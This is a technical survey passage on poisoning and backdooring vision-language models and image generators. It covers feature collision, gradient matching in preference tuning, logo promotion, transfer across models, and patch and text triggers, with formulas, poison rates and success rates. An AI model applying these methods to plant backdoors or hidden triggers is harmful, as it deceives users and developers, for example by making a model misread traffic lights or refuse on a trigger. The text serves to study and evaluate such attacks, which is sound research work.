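$$\langle g_i, g_j \rangle = \langle h_i, h_j \rangle \, \langle \delta_i, \delta_j \rangle$$

Here g is the gradient from one example, which determines how training on it changes the layer's weights, h is the layer's input, and δ is the gradient of the loss at the layer's output. The angle brackets are inner products, which are large and positive when two vectors point the same way. Two poisons move the weights in the same direction when their inputs are alike and their texts require the same change in the output. In the Trump attack, the altered images all have features like Trump's and the texts all name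 Biden, so both factors should be positive.

As a rough calculation, suppose that 50 poisons each push the weights equally hard. If the alignment between any two of them is 0.9, where 1 means the same direction, their average push is about 95% as strong as a single poison's. If the alignment is only 0.1, most of the effect cancels and the average is about 34% as strong. Choosing consistent examples could therefore make the same number of poisons almost three times as strong.

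Zhang and colleagues report that MP-Nav significantly improves Shadowcast and AtoB, an earlier attack on text–image retrieval, while preserving the models' general performance. In later filtering experiments, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a vision-language model on unfiltered data containing MP-Nav poisons. The attack succeeded 94.33% of the time, and the model was 88.33% accurate on clean inputs. This is a useful independent sign that the attack can work, but it comes from a single training run. It also doesn't show how much MP-Nav's selection of concepts and examples contributed, because that would require running the same attack with randomly chosen ones.

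The method has a drawback for an attacker who wants to harm a particular politician or product, because they can't always pick the most convenient pair. Trump and Biden are already fairly similar as concepts, as are two dashboard lights, so these tasks may leave less room for improvement than a random pair would.

### Added content and promotion

An attacker may leave the correct answer in place and add malicious content to it. *Shadow-Activated Backdoor Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yin, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents BadMLLM, an attack that does this whenever an answer concerns a chosen object. For instance, an attacker could make the model add a false safety warning to every answer about one make of car.

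BadMLLM targets conversations of several rounds in which users upload their own photographs and ask whatever they like. An attacker can't expect these users to paste a special patch into their pictures, so the attack works without an added trigger. The object in the photograph could still be called a trigger, but users supply it unknowingly. The attack may be harder to notice than Shadowcast, because users who see the car named correctly have little reason to doubt the next sentence.

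Commercial promotion is a natural use for this kind of poisoning. *VenomRec* (2026) attacks recommender systems that use a multimodal language model to process item pictures and descriptions. The attacker alters both together to make the system recommend chosen items more often. On three real-world datasets, this worked better than altering only the picture or only the text, and it was harder to detect. Here again, shoppers do nothing to trigger the attack.

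The clearest numbers on promotion come from image generators. In *Silent Branding Attack* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2025), the attacker edits logos into training pictures so that the logos blend into the scene. A model trained on enough pictures with the same logo starts to reproduce it in new images, even when the prompt doesn't mention the brand. The new images still match their prompts and look as good as before.

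*What's Pulling the Strings?* (2025) measured how such an effect grows during training. The researchers copied 125 photographs with clear Pepsi branding to make 500 poisoned examples, about 0.5% of the training set, and fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1 on these together with 100,000 ordinary captioned images. After two passes through the data, the model still drew cola without any brand. After the third, most of its images had something resembling the Pepsi logo, though few showed it clearly enough for a person to recognise directly. The share with a clearly recognisable logo was 3.4% after four passes, 29.0% after six and 54.8% after ten.

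By the tenth pass, the model had trained on each Pepsi photograph 40 times. A developer who stopped after two passes would have seen no branding, despite using the same poisoned data. The length of training therefore matters as well as the poison rate. Shadowcast's results on LLaVA-1.5 came from a single pass, and a longer run might need fewer poisons to reach the same success rate.

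## Perturbations computed from the training gradient

Feature collision targets only the encoder's output. An attacker with a copy of the whole model can instead alter pixels so that the resulting weight updates during training push the model toward the false answer. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) introduced this method, called gradient matching, for image classifiers. *DPOison-VL* (Jian and Yang, October 2026) applied it to vision-language models, where it worked far better than feature collision.

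### A problem inside a problem

The attacker chooses the images, the developer trains on them, and the attacker cares only about the model that comes out. For one target photograph x_t and one false answer y_adv, the problem is

$$\min_{\delta} \; \ell\big(x_t, y_{adv}; \theta_\delta\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta_\delta = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \sum_{i} \ell(x_i + \delta_i, y_i; \theta)$$

Here ℓ is the loss on one example. The right side is the developer's ordinary training on all the examples, which produces the weights θ_δ. The left side is the attacker's choice of pixel changes δ, which must stay within the budget ε and are zero for every image the attacker doesn't control.

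To solve this exactly, the attacker would need to know how each pixel affects the final weights after thousands of updates. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) describes the same difficulty in reinforcement learning, where the exact derivative requires solving linear systems and computing second derivatives, which takes a lot of computation. MetaPoison, an earlier attack on classifiers, looked only two training steps ahead, but it repeated the calculation for 24 copies of the network. Geiping and colleagues estimate that it requires 8,893 passes through the training data, which would take one graphics processor more than 500 days for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs.

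Their own method looks at a single update. Let g_t be the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to the weights, g_c and g_p the gradients from the clean and the poisoned examples, and η the learning rate. One training step subtracts η(g_c + g_p) from the weights, so the attacker's loss changes by approximately

$$-\eta \, \langle g_t, \; g_c + g_p \rangle$$

Only g_p depends on the altered pixels, so the attacker tries to make it point in the same direction as g_t, and doesn't need the clean data to do this. Suppose a model has two weights, g_t is (3, 4) and the learning rate is 0.01. A poison gradient of (4, 3) has an inner product of 24 with g_t, so it lowers the attacker's loss by 0.24. A poison gradient of (4, −3) has the same length, but its inner product with g_t is zero, so it doesn't lower the loss.

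Geiping and colleagues maximise the cosine similarity of the two gradients. This measure ignores the gradients' lengths, which vary widely over a training run. For small, thin networks, they found that matching the lengths as well made the attack stronger. At each step, the attacker computes how changing each pixel would change the direction of the poison gradient, adjusts the pixels accordingly, and brings any change that exceeds the budget back within it. This search works for pixels because they can change by tiny amounts. *Winter Soldier* (2025) uses gradient matching to poison the text that language models train on, and because words can't change by tiny amounts, it has to search over token probabilities instead.

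With a frozen encoder, a perfect feature collision also matches gradients, because identical features with the same caption produce the same update. But gradient matching can use any of the many other images that could produce a similar update. It can also take into account the encoder's weights, which feature collision treats as fixed.

### Results on classifiers trained from scratch

In *Witches' Brew*, the attacker chooses one photograph in advance, for instance of an otter, and wants the classifier to label it a Labrador. The poisons are correctly labeled photographs of Labradors. The developer trains a new network from random starting weights. The attacker knows the network's architecture but not its starting weights.

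Feature collision nearly always fails in this setting because the features keep changing. On CIFAR-10, with a standard 18-layer network, 1% of the images poisoned and changes of up to 16 steps out of 255, feature collision succeeded 1.25% of the time, MetaPoison 42.5% and gradient matching 90%. On ImageNet, gradient matching succeeded in 80% of trials with only 0.05% of the images altered, by at most 8 steps. Making the poisons took less than four hours on one processor.

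It's somewhat surprising that this works, since the attacker aligns the gradients at one set of weights and the developer's network passes through thousands of others. Geiping and colleagues prove that the attacker's loss keeps falling if the gradients stay aligned and the training steps are small enough. They can't prove that the gradients stay aligned, so they measured the alignment during training. On average, it stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data but turned negative after an early phase on clean data.

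When the developer randomly cropped and flipped the training images, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 32.5%. It recovered to 91.25% when the attacker applied similar random edits while making the poisons.

### Correct preferences with altered images

In preference tuning, a developer gives the model pairs of answers to the same question, with one answer in each pair marked as better. Training makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one.

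Jian and Yang attack direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference tuning. One of their poisons consists of a photograph of Biden, the question "Who is this person?", a preferred answer that names Biden and a rejected answer that names Trump. An honest annotator would also prefer the first answer. The poison differs from a clean example only in its pixel values, which are changed by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

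The loss on such an example is

$$-\log \sigma(\beta m), \qquad m = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid I, x)}{\pi_{ref}(y^+ \mid I, x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid I, x)}{\pi_{ref}(y^- \mid I, x)}$$

π_θ is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, and π_ref is the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model assigns to it. y⁺ is the better answer and y⁻ the worse one. σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant, set to 0.1 in these experiments. The two models are identical at the start, so m is zero. Training raises m by moving probability from the worse answer to the better one.

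The attacker wants the model to prefer the false answer, "Biden", for photographs of Trump. Jian and Yang measure progress with a preference margin T, which is the average score of the correct answer minus that of the false one over a set of unaltered Trump photographs. An answer's score is its log-probability divided by its length. When T is below zero, the model prefers "Biden" on average. Jian and Yang replace g_t with the gradient of T and use a 200-step search to alter the Biden photographs to match it.

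### Picking the strongest poisons

The search produces more poisons than the attacker will use. For the Trump task, Jian and Yang made 1,195 candidate pairs from 277 photographs. They rank each candidate z by a preference displacement score:

$$\psi(z) = \langle \nabla T(\theta_0), \; \nabla \mathcal{L}_{DPO}(z; \theta_0) \rangle$$

This score is the same single-step estimate, computed for one example at the starting weights θ₀. A high score means training on that example should lower the margin a lot. The attacker keeps the highest-scoring pairs, even if several share a photograph.

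On the car-colour task, the changes in the margin predicted by the score closely matched those measured after one step on the full training set. The lowest-scoring candidates raised the margin, so poorly chosen poisons could work against the attacker.

### How far the inversion theorem reaches

Preference tuning takes many steps, so Jian and Yang extend the estimate to H steps of gradient descent:

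$$T(\theta_H) \;\le\; T(\theta_0) - H\eta\,(A_0 - D_H)$$

A₀ is the average of the score ψ over the whole training set, clean and poisoned. D_H is a penalty for the drift of the weights from the point where the attacker computed the scores, and it grows with the number of steps. If A₀ exceeds a threshold κ, the right side is negative and the model must, on average, prefer the false answer.

The theorem also shows that the attacker needs fewer poisons if their average score is higher. Suppose the threshold is 1 and the clean examples have an average score of zero. If the poisons average 21, the attacker needs one for every 20 clean examples, or 5%. If they average 51, 2% is enough. If they average less than 1, no number of them will meet the condition.

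This guarantee is narrower than the term "preference inversion" suggests. It covers the average over the photographs the attacker used to make the poisons, so it doesn't extend to new photographs. It assumes smooth functions, bounded gradients and plain gradient descent on the full training set, whereas the experiments used small batches, LoRA and AdamW, an optimizer that rescales each update. It also doesn't show that any real set of poisons reaches the threshold.

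The condition is also not necessary for a successful attack. On the car-colour task, the margin was still approaching zero after two passes through the data, the usual length of training in these experiments, yet the trained model gave the false answer for about two-thirds of new photographs. The theorem is best read as an explanation of why aligned gradients and high-scoring poisons help. The evidence that the attack works comes from the experiments.

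### Results on Qwen3-VL and InternVL

Jian and Yang attacked four open models: Qwen3-VL with 2 and 8 billion parameters, and InternVL3.5 with 1 and 8 billion. In the three main tasks, the model should call Trump "Biden", a red car blue, or a red traffic light green. The clean data consisted of 12,283 preference pairs, and the main attacks added poisons equal to 2% or 5% of that number, so roughly 250 or 610 pairs. The table gives success rates for the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on 200 new photographs per task, averaged over three runs:

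| Method | Trump called Biden (2% poison) | Red car called blue (5%) | Red light called green (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 0.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Random noise | 2.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Feature collision | 12.5% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| Gradient matching, random choice of poisons | 74.2% | 59.5% | 91.8% |
| Gradient matching, highest-scoring poisons | 79.8% | 66.5% | 98.0% |
| Wrong preferences on unaltered images | 83.8% | 64.0% | 98.5% |

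Most of the effect comes from the pixel changes, with the choice of poisons adding 6 or 7 points. The last row shows a cruder attack, in which the training data openly marks "Biden" as the preferred answer for photographs of Trump. Gradient matching does about as well without any false labels. Its small lead on the car task is within the margin of error for 200 photographs.

Feature collision probably failed because the collision was incomplete. Jian and Yang instead suggest that preferences between answers involve finer distinctions than class labels do, but training on a perfect collision would be equivalent to the crude attack in the last row, which works. Qwen3-VL's design may be partly responsible for the incomplete collision, because its language model also receives features from intermediate depths of the encoder, and matching only the final features would leave those unchanged. *The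 Alignment Illusion* reports that feature collision works in preference training of image generators, with success rates of up to 96.88%.

Larger models were not consistently more vulnerable. With 5% poison, the larger Qwen3-VL labeled red cars blue 86.0% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the smaller one. The smaller Qwen3-VL was more vulnerable on the traffic-light task and on the junk-food task from Shadowcast. On the junk-food task, 2% poison made it describe the food as healthy in 97.0% of cases, compared with 87.0% for the larger Qwen3-VL and 48.5% for the larger InternVL3.5.

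The poisoned models' scores on VizWiz and GQA hardly changed. Jian and Yang also report high "clean accuracy", but they measured it on photographs of Biden, blue cars and green lights, where the attacker's answer is correct. A model that called every car blue would get a perfect score on the blue car photographs. Photographs of white or black cars would have been a better test of whether the damage is confined to red cars.

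The altered images are close to the originals, but not visually identical by every measure. Pixel values typically changed by about 5 steps out of 255. Structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images, ranged from 0.87 to 0.90. LPIPS, which is higher when the difference is more visible, was 0.15 for the Biden photographs and 0.24 for the cars. Jian and Yang call the changes visually subtle, and the language model GPT-6-luna checked whether the images kept their meaning. No one has tested whether a human reviewer would notice the noise.

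### What the attacker has to know

Gradient matching requires much more access to the model than feature collision. Xu and colleagues' Shadowcast needs only the vision encoder, whereas Jian and Yang's attacker computes gradients through the whole model and needs the exact weights from which preference tuning starts. This access is realistic if the developer downloads a public model and tunes it directly, but not if the developer first runs instruction tuning on private data, because the attacker then lacks the starting weights. Poisons made on one model still affect others, but much less. Gradient matching also takes more computation. Jian and Yang made their poisons on four H100 processors, while Shadowcast needed only one workstation card.

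Nobody appears to have published a test of gradient matching on ordinary visual instruction tuning without a trigger. The closest experiment is in *Poison Once, Control Anywhere* by Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025). They fine-tuned models that operate a phone by reading its screen, including a version of LLaVA. They left the text unchanged and altered pixel values in training screenshots by up to 8 out of 255, so that the training gradient would match that of a screenshot containing a trigger and paired with a malicious action, such as uploading a photo. With a small patch as the trigger, the LLaVA-based model took the attacker's action 91% of the time.

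The attack targets supervised fine-tuning on images and text, which suggests gradient matching isn't limited to preference data. But the attacker has to place a visible trigger on the screen at the time of use, and the poison rates were high. In a comparison with a moving pattern as the trigger, the attack succeeded 80% of the time with a tenth of the data poisoned and 87% of the time with a fifth.

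The result is also harder to explain than the other two. In *Witches' Brew* and *DPOison-VL*, the poisons already contain the answer the attacker wants, and the altered pixels only make the model associate it with the wrong image. Wang and colleagues take their screenshots from the training set and do not require the accompanying text to contain the malicious action, so the pixel changes alone have to make the model more likely to produce it. An independent replication would be valuable, especially one that removed the trigger and used a poison rate of 1% or 2%.

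## Whether poisoned images work on other models and training recipes

An attacker who posts altered photographs usually doesn't know which model a developer will train on them, so the attacker has to make the poisons with a surrogate, whose vision encoder may differ from the developer's. The attacker also can't control how the developer trains the model or what other data it learns from. Poisons keep part of their effect when the model changes, though how much varies widely between tasks. It is less certain that they survive a different training recipe. Shadowcast never succeeded in an independent test on LLaVA-1.5, the main model in its original experiments.

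### Shadowcast poisons made with another model

Xu and colleagues made poisoned images with InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2 and added them to LLaVA-1.5's training data. The three models have different vision encoders, connectors and language models. The attack succeeded less often than with images made on LLaVA-1.5's own encoder, but Xu and colleagues conclude that it "generally remains potent". They report a similar drop when they trained MiniGPT-v2 on poisoned images made with LLaVA-1.5.

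The success rates are plotted but not stated, so it is hard to tell how high a rate "potent" describes. The trend is more informative. The rate rose with the number of poisons on all four tasks for InstructBLIP's poisons, and on three of the four for MiniGPT-v2's. This matters most for the video-game task, where a clean LLaVA-1.5 already gives the attacker's answer about half the time, because errors that become more common as the attacker adds poisons probably come from the poisons. The exception was the junk-food task with MiniGPT-v2's poisons, so that combination is weaker evidence of transfer.

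Transferred poisons can produce complete false answers as well as small shifts. The Shadowcast paper opens with two examples from LLaVA-1.5 trained on poisons made with MiniGPT-v2. In one, the model gives a false name, and in the other, it gives a persuasive false description.

The experiment doesn't show which surrogate is better. InstructBLIP's training randomly crops and resizes images, so Xu and colleagues did the same when making poisons with InstructBLIP. They didn't do this with MiniGPT-v2, so any difference between the two could come from the cropping and resizing instead of the encoders.

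### Why part of the effect carries over

The earlier calculation for a single linear feature also helps here. Coordinated pixel changes moved the feature by about 10,600w and random noise by about 10w, where w is the size of each weight. Now suppose that the surrogate's encoder and the developer's encoder each have such a feature, and that their weights have the same sign for a share a of the pixel values. Changes made for the surrogate then move the developer's feature by

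$$(2a - 1) \times 10{,}600\,w$$

If the signs agree only by chance, a is 0.5 and the changes have no effect beyond noise. If they agree for 55% of the values, the feature moves by about 1,060w, which is a tenth of the full effect but about a hundred times the effect of noise. Encoders that learned from similar pictures probably agree at least this much on some features, so we would expect partial transfer. More poisons plausibly help because many weak pushes in the same direction can add up.

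A different kind of attack, in which someone alters an image before showing it to a finished model, provides some evidence that the encoder is the important part. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, built versions of LLaVA-1.5 with different encoders and attacked each one. They scored the models' captions by how well they agreed with human captions. With the standard CLIP encoder, their strongest attack, using a pixel budget of 8, lowered the average score from 100.3 to 1.1. With an encoder whose training included altered images, the score under attack was 41.6.

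They also tried keeping the CLIP encoder and training the connector and language model on altered images. The score on ordinary images fell to 54.8, and the score under attack was still about zero. Replacing the encoder also helped in OpenFlamingo, which normally uses the same CLIP encoder as LLaVA-1.5 but has a different language model. The weakness therefore seems to come with the encoder, whichever language model is used.

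This evidence applies to poisoning only by analogy. Malik and colleagues also recomputed these attacks for each model, so the scores don't measure how well an image made for one encoder works on another. But a feature-collision poison should produce the same features in two assistants that use the same frozen encoder, even if their language models differ.

Another of their measurements suggests why transfer between different encoders is incomplete. When they added random noise to the attacked images, the cosine similarity between the features of those images and those of the originals rose from 0.53 to 0.71. The same noise changed the features of ordinary images much less. The attack evidently depended on fine details that noise could disrupt, and a different encoder may not respond to those details the same way.

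### Transfer in preference tuning

Jian and Yang tested transfer by making poisons on the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL with gradient matching, then using them in preference tuning of three other models. The table shows how often each model gave the attacker's answer for new photographs. The top row is the direct attack on the model used to make the poisons.

| Model trained on the poisons | Trump called Biden | Red car called blue | Red light called green |
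|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B (direct attack) | 79.8% | 66.5% | 98.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 16.0% | 15.0% | 42.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 12.5% | 18.5% | 41.0% |
| InternVL3.5-1B | 20.5% | 15.5% | 59.0% |

When Jian and Yang trained the three other models on the same pairs with unaltered images, no attack success rate exceeded 0.5%, so the pixel changes caused nearly all of the effect. The transferred attacks succeeded between about a sixth and three-fifths as often as the direct attack, but this comparison is rough because Jian and Yang don't state the poison rate for the transfer runs.

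The poisoned images transferred no better to the larger Qwen3-VL than to the InternVL models, even though that model belongs to the same family as the surrogate. This may be because the Qwen team trains the vision encoder together with the language model, so the two sizes probably don't have identical encoders. An attacker can't assume that a small public model is a good stand-in for a larger one in the same family.

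InternVL's low success rates on the Trump task are hard to interpret because these models often refuse to identify people, which limits the success rate however well the poison transfers. After poisoned training, InternVL3.5-8B named Biden in 12.5% of photographs of Trump, but it also named him in only 12.0% of photographs of Biden. The smaller InternVL correctly identified Biden in 48.5% of his photographs, so its 20.5% success rate on the Trump task is better evidence that transfer was incomplete.

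Even a partial effect could be serious in the traffic-light task, because a model that calls 42% of red lights green is dangerous to anyone who relies on it.

### A re-test with no successes

*BackdoorVLM*, a benchmark from November 2025, included Shadowcast among its twelve attacks. The goal was to make a model say "banana" when asked about a car. The training data combined 20,000 clean examples with 200 images of bananas altered to have features like those of cars. The attack had a 0.0% success rate on both LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL after they were trained on this data.

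The setup differed from the original in several ways:

| | Original Shadowcast tests on LLaVA-1.5 | Re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Clean examples | 3,500 detailed descriptions | 20,000 captions, question–answer pairs and dialogues |
| Poisons | 5 to 200 | 200 |
| False answer | Biden for Trump, and three others | Banana for car |
| Vision encoder | Frozen | Frozen |
| Language model | LoRA | All weights trained |
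| Passes through the data | One | Two |
| Search for pixel changes | 2,000 steps of 0.2, later 0.1 | 1,000 steps of 1 |

The step sizes are on a scale of 0 to 255. Both teams allowed a total change of 8.

### Possible causes of the failure

Training the encoder can't be the cause, because both setups froze it. Training all of the language model's weights might have lowered the attack's success rate, but probably not to zero. In the benchmark's tests with a patch trigger and a 5% poisoning rate, LLaVA-1.5 swapped cars for bananas 82.3% of the time with LoRA and 64.8% of the time with full training.

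The larger size of the clean set doesn't explain much by itself. The poison rate was about 1%, close to the level at which the original attack passed 60%. The model trained on poisons 400 times over two passes, compared with 50 times for 50 poisons in the original single pass. Some of the benchmark's trigger attacks also taught LLaVA-1.5 the same swap with 200 examples, so 200 can be enough when the training signal is clear.

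A more plausible problem is that the clean data contained correct examples of cars. Cars are common in everyday photographs, while the original 3,500 examples probably included few pictures of Trump. *BackdoorVLM* also kept unaltered car examples in the training data for this task so that a backdoored model would say "banana" only when the trigger is present. Shadowcast has no trigger, so if its run included these examples, they contradicted the poisons.

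Such a conflict could produce a success rate of exactly zero even if the poisons had changed the model. Suppose that 500 clean examples connect car features with "car" and 200 poisons connect the same features with "banana". A model that learned these proportions would give "banana" a probability of about 29%. If it always chose the more likely word, it would output "car" every time.

*BackdoorVLM* attributes Shadowcast's poor result to the choice of concepts. It describes Shadowcast as a method for swapping similar things, and a car and a banana are in very different categories. This may be part of the reason, since MP-Nav, which looks for similar concepts, did well in Li and colleagues' independent run. But similarity isn't enough by itself, because feature collision mostly failed in Jian and Yang's preference tuning even with the original Trump and Biden images.

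A car and a banana are also probably not too far apart for a pixel budget of 8. In another experiment, Malik and colleagues altered ordinary photographs to make LLaVA-1.5 produce chosen captions that did not describe them. With the standard CLIP encoder, this worked almost every time. The comparison is imperfect because many different sets of features could lead to the same caption, whereas feature collision has to match the features of a particular photograph. Malik and colleagues also ran 10,000 search steps, ten times as many as the re-test.

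This also suggests that the re-test's poisons may have been poor copies of the originals. *BackdoorVLM* reports following the original setup, but its steps were five to ten times as large. Large steps reach the limit of 8 quickly but make it harder to find a precise match near the end of the search. The benchmark also doesn't name the encoder it used to make the images. If it made them once with CLIP's encoder and used them on both models, the Qwen2.5-VL result would also test transfer.

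The published results don't show which of these causes were responsible. Contradictory car examples and inaccurate collisions seem most likely, perhaps together, and the choice of concepts could have made both worse. It would help to measure how close the altered bananas' features came to those of the cars, and to add the original Trump and Biden poisons to the 20,000-example recipe. If those poisons worked there, neither the size of the clean set nor the full training of the language model could explain the failure.

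The zero result comes from a different task under different conditions, so it doesn't refute the original results. But it means that a 95% success rate with 50 poisons can't safely be assumed for other concepts or datasets. It is also weak evidence that a developer's model is safe, because an attacker can choose a rarer subject and make the poisons more carefully.

### Models and recipes still to test

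Together, these experiments test Shadowcast in instruction tuning of LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-v2 and Qwen2.5-VL. They cover the newer Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 only in preference tuning. An attack that works in preference tuning might not work in instruction tuning, where the model learns from single answers and the poisons are mixed with different clean data.

More training on the same mixture didn't remove the poison's effect when Jian and Yang trained Qwen3-VL-2B for five passes with 8% poison, made by gradient matching. The Trump and traffic-light attacks were strong by the second pass and stayed that way. The car-colour attack peaked at the second pass and then declined somewhat, but remained effective.

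Neither Xu and colleagues nor *BackdoorVLM* reports a run that also trained the vision encoder on Shadowcast's poisoned samples. This gap matters because some developers now train the encoder during fine-tuning, and doing so defeated the single-image attack in Shafahi and colleagues' tests on a small classifier.

The clean datasets are also small by current standards. The instruction stage of LLaVA-OneVision-2 uses more than 2,000 times as many samples as the re-test did. A test at that scale would need to vary the number of clean examples of the targeted concept separately from the total dataset size.

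## Image patches and text phrases as backdoor triggers

A backdoor is harder to detect than most of the attacks described so far, because ordinary questions don't reveal it. Text triggers work almost every time, even at low poison rates. Image triggers are much less predictable, because they pass through the vision encoder before reaching the language model.

### How training ties a trigger to a response

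An attacker might want the model to refuse to answer whenever an image contains a certain patch. A clean triplet might contain a photograph of a bird, a question about the colour of its belly and the answer "brown". The attacker pastes the patch into the photograph, keeps the question and replaces the answer with a refusal. The attacker then repeats this with other triplets, using the same patch and refusal each time. These are dirty-label poisons, since a reviewer could see that the refusal doesn't fit the question.

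The model learns to connect the patch with the refusal because doing so lowers the training loss. With 200 poisons among 20,000 clean examples, a model that doesn't use the patch minimizes its loss by giving the refusal a probability of about 1% on every input, so its loss on each poison is −log 0.01, or about 4.6. If it connects the patch with the refusal, that loss falls almost to zero, and its loss on the clean examples doesn't rise. The birds and questions differ from one poison to the next, so their effects on the weights partly cancel, while the effect of the patch adds up.

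The model keeps its normal behaviour because no clean example contains the patch. The 20,000 clean examples keep training it to answer when the patch is absent, without counteracting what it learns from patched images. Feature collision lacks this advantage because clean pictures of the same subject counteract its poisoned examples.

### Triggers for a frozen encoder

All this assumes that the language model can detect the patch. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2024) showed in *VL-Trojan* why a frozen image encoder makes this difficult. They attacked OpenFlamingo, an open model in which instruction tuning changes only the layers that connect a frozen encoder to a frozen language model. An encoder that is also trained can learn to give patched images distinct features, but a frozen one often gives them nearly the same features as the originals. The training data then pairs nearly identical features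 with two different answers, and the clean answer is far more common.

Their solution is to design a patch that the frozen encoder already reacts to strongly. They search for the patch that minimises

$$\alpha\,\big[\,s(\hat v, v) + s(\hat v, c)\,\big] \;-\; \beta\, s(\hat v, \hat v')$$

Here s is cosine similarity, v holds the features of the original image, v̂ those of the patched image, v̂′ those of another patched image, and c those of the original's caption. α and β are weights. The first part moves patched images away from the originals and their captions. The second gathers the patched images into one cluster, so the connecting layers have only one new kind of input to recognise.

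The image patch depends on the encoder, so the attack also uses a text trigger for cases where the attacker doesn't know which encoder the developer uses. A search builds a short string one character at a time. At each step it tries every permitted character and keeps the few strings that change the prompt's features most. The search requires only the output of some text encoder, and the strings depended less on access to the victim model than the patches did.

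Liang and colleagues report a 99.82% success rate for an attack that uses 116 poisoned samples, 62.52 percentage points higher than the attacks they compared it with. The attacker contributes data but does not control the tuning, and has access only to the victim's vision encoder.

### When the attacker's data looks different from the user's

Someone who poisons a public dataset can't know what pictures users will upload later. Some of the same researchers studied this problem in *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift* (Liang, Liang and colleagues). They used an image generator to redraw the training pictures in an expressionist or a realist style, then tested the poisoned models on ordinary photographs. They also had language models shorten or lengthen the questions and answers. The goal was always to make OpenFlamingo mention a banana in its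 caption.

Liang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models*, an earlier version of the study, give exact success rates for training and test pictures of the same kind:

| Trigger | 0.1% poison | 0.5% | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.7% | 24.1% | 75.2% | 99.5% |
| Pattern blended over the whole image | 44.9% | 92.1% | 96.8% | 99.8% |

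At 5% poison, the patch's success rate fell from 99.5% to 7.7% when every training picture was expressionist, and was 14.3% when every one was realist. The blended pattern stayed above 98% in both cases. Liang and colleagues suggest that the model fails to separate the patch from the style of the training pictures, so it doesn't treat the patch on a photograph as the same signal. The patch still worked well when up to about 90% of the training pictures were redrawn and the rest were ordinary, though the realist set began to cause failures near that point.

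Changes to the wording did much less harm. Rare characters were the most effective text triggers. With 0.5% poison, one six-character string with special symbols succeeded over 99% of the time, while a more ordinary trigger of the same length succeeded 4.8% of the time. Clean data rarely contains such symbols, so almost nothing weakens their connection with the attacker's answer.

The researchers used these findings to design MABA, which places special symbols around important words and blends a yellow oval into the part of the image that most supports the correct caption. They score how well a trigger withstands a change of style by dividing its success rate after the change by its original rate, with a cap of 1. They report that MABA raised the patch's average score across three models from 0.318 to 0.682. The individual scores in their table average 0.27 and 0.61, which still shows an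 improvement but makes the published averages unreliable. The plain blended pattern scored 0.99, although it's easier to see. The earlier version says that the researchers chose a yellow oval because it looks somewhat like a banana, so it might work less well for an answer unrelated to bananas.

*Poisoning Visual Instruction Tuning of Vision-Language Models* ran its most realistic test on 350,000 instruction examples from several sources. At a poison rate of 0.2%, the attack's success rate reached about 97%. The paper variously gives this figure as 97%, "over 97%" and "up to 97%", so it is best read as the top result rather than a typical one. Although the poison rate is low, it amounts to 700 poisoned examples, more than three times as many as in the main tests in *BackdoorVLM*.

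### Twelve attacks under the same conditions

Papers on backdoors use different models, datasets and goals, so their success rates are hard to compare. *BackdoorVLM* ran twelve attacks on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL with the same training recipe. Three of the attacks use text triggers, five alter or replace images, and four combine text with an image trigger. The main tests use about 1% poisoned data and a frozen vision encoder, as in the Shadowcast re-test.

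The benchmark has five goals. The model should give a fixed refusal, add a fixed sentence to the end of a correct answer, comply with harmful requests, call a car a banana, or describe whatever image it receives as the Mona Lisa. The table gives success rates for four of these goals, with LLaVA-1.5 first and Qwen2.5-VL second:

| Trigger | Refusal | Added sentence | Car called banana | Mona Lisa |
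|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up word in the question | 100.0% / 99.9% | 100.0% / 100.0% | 73.0% / 77.5% | 98.4% / 99.0% |
| Small noise patch | 0.0% / 5.2% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 17.1% / 19.9% | 0.6% / 3.0% |
| Pattern blended over the whole image | 97.3% / 64.3% | 93.5% / 29.9% | 70.2% / 36.3% | 93.8% / 72.2% |
| Word and patch together | 100.0% / 100.0% | 99.2% / 99.9% | 77.5% / 38.8% | 98.7% / 98.5% |

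The patch is a 30-by-30-pixel square of noise at a random position. It touches at most 16 of the 576 cells in LLaVA-1.5's image grid, and fewer if someone adds it to a large photograph that the model then shrinks. The blended pattern is a cartoon laid over the photograph at 20% opacity, which affects every cell. It can change a pixel value by up to 51 out of 255, so a careful viewer should notice it.

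A model that can't yet distinguish patched images gives the refusal a probability of about 1% and almost never chooses it, so the patch's score of exactly zero would be expected. With 1,000 poisons, a poison rate of about 5%, the patch produced the refusal 99.0% of the time on LLaVA-1.5. Training for more than two passes also made the patch more effective at the 1% poison rate, though mainly for goals such as refusal that don't depend on what the picture shows. A developer therefore can't treat the zero as a sign that small patches are harmless.

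The car-to-banana swap was harder to achieve than refusal with almost every trigger. A refusal is always the same sentence, whereas the swap requires the model to write a normal answer with one word changed. The patch's success rate on the swap also overstates its effect, because the poisoned LLaVA-1.5 called 11.2% of cars bananas even without the patch. Adding the patch raised that rate by only about six points.

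Text triggers have a practical disadvantage that these success rates don't measure. Someone has to put the made-up word into the question, and an attacker rarely controls what other people type. An image trigger can reach the model when a user uploads a picture that the attacker posted online.

### Why the text half of a two-part trigger dominates

An attacker might want a backdoor that needs both a word and a patch, because a tester is unlikely to use both by accident. In practice, the model mostly learns the word. After training on poisoned examples containing both, LLaVA-1.5 gave the refusal 100.0% of the time for the word alone and 0.0% for the patch alone.

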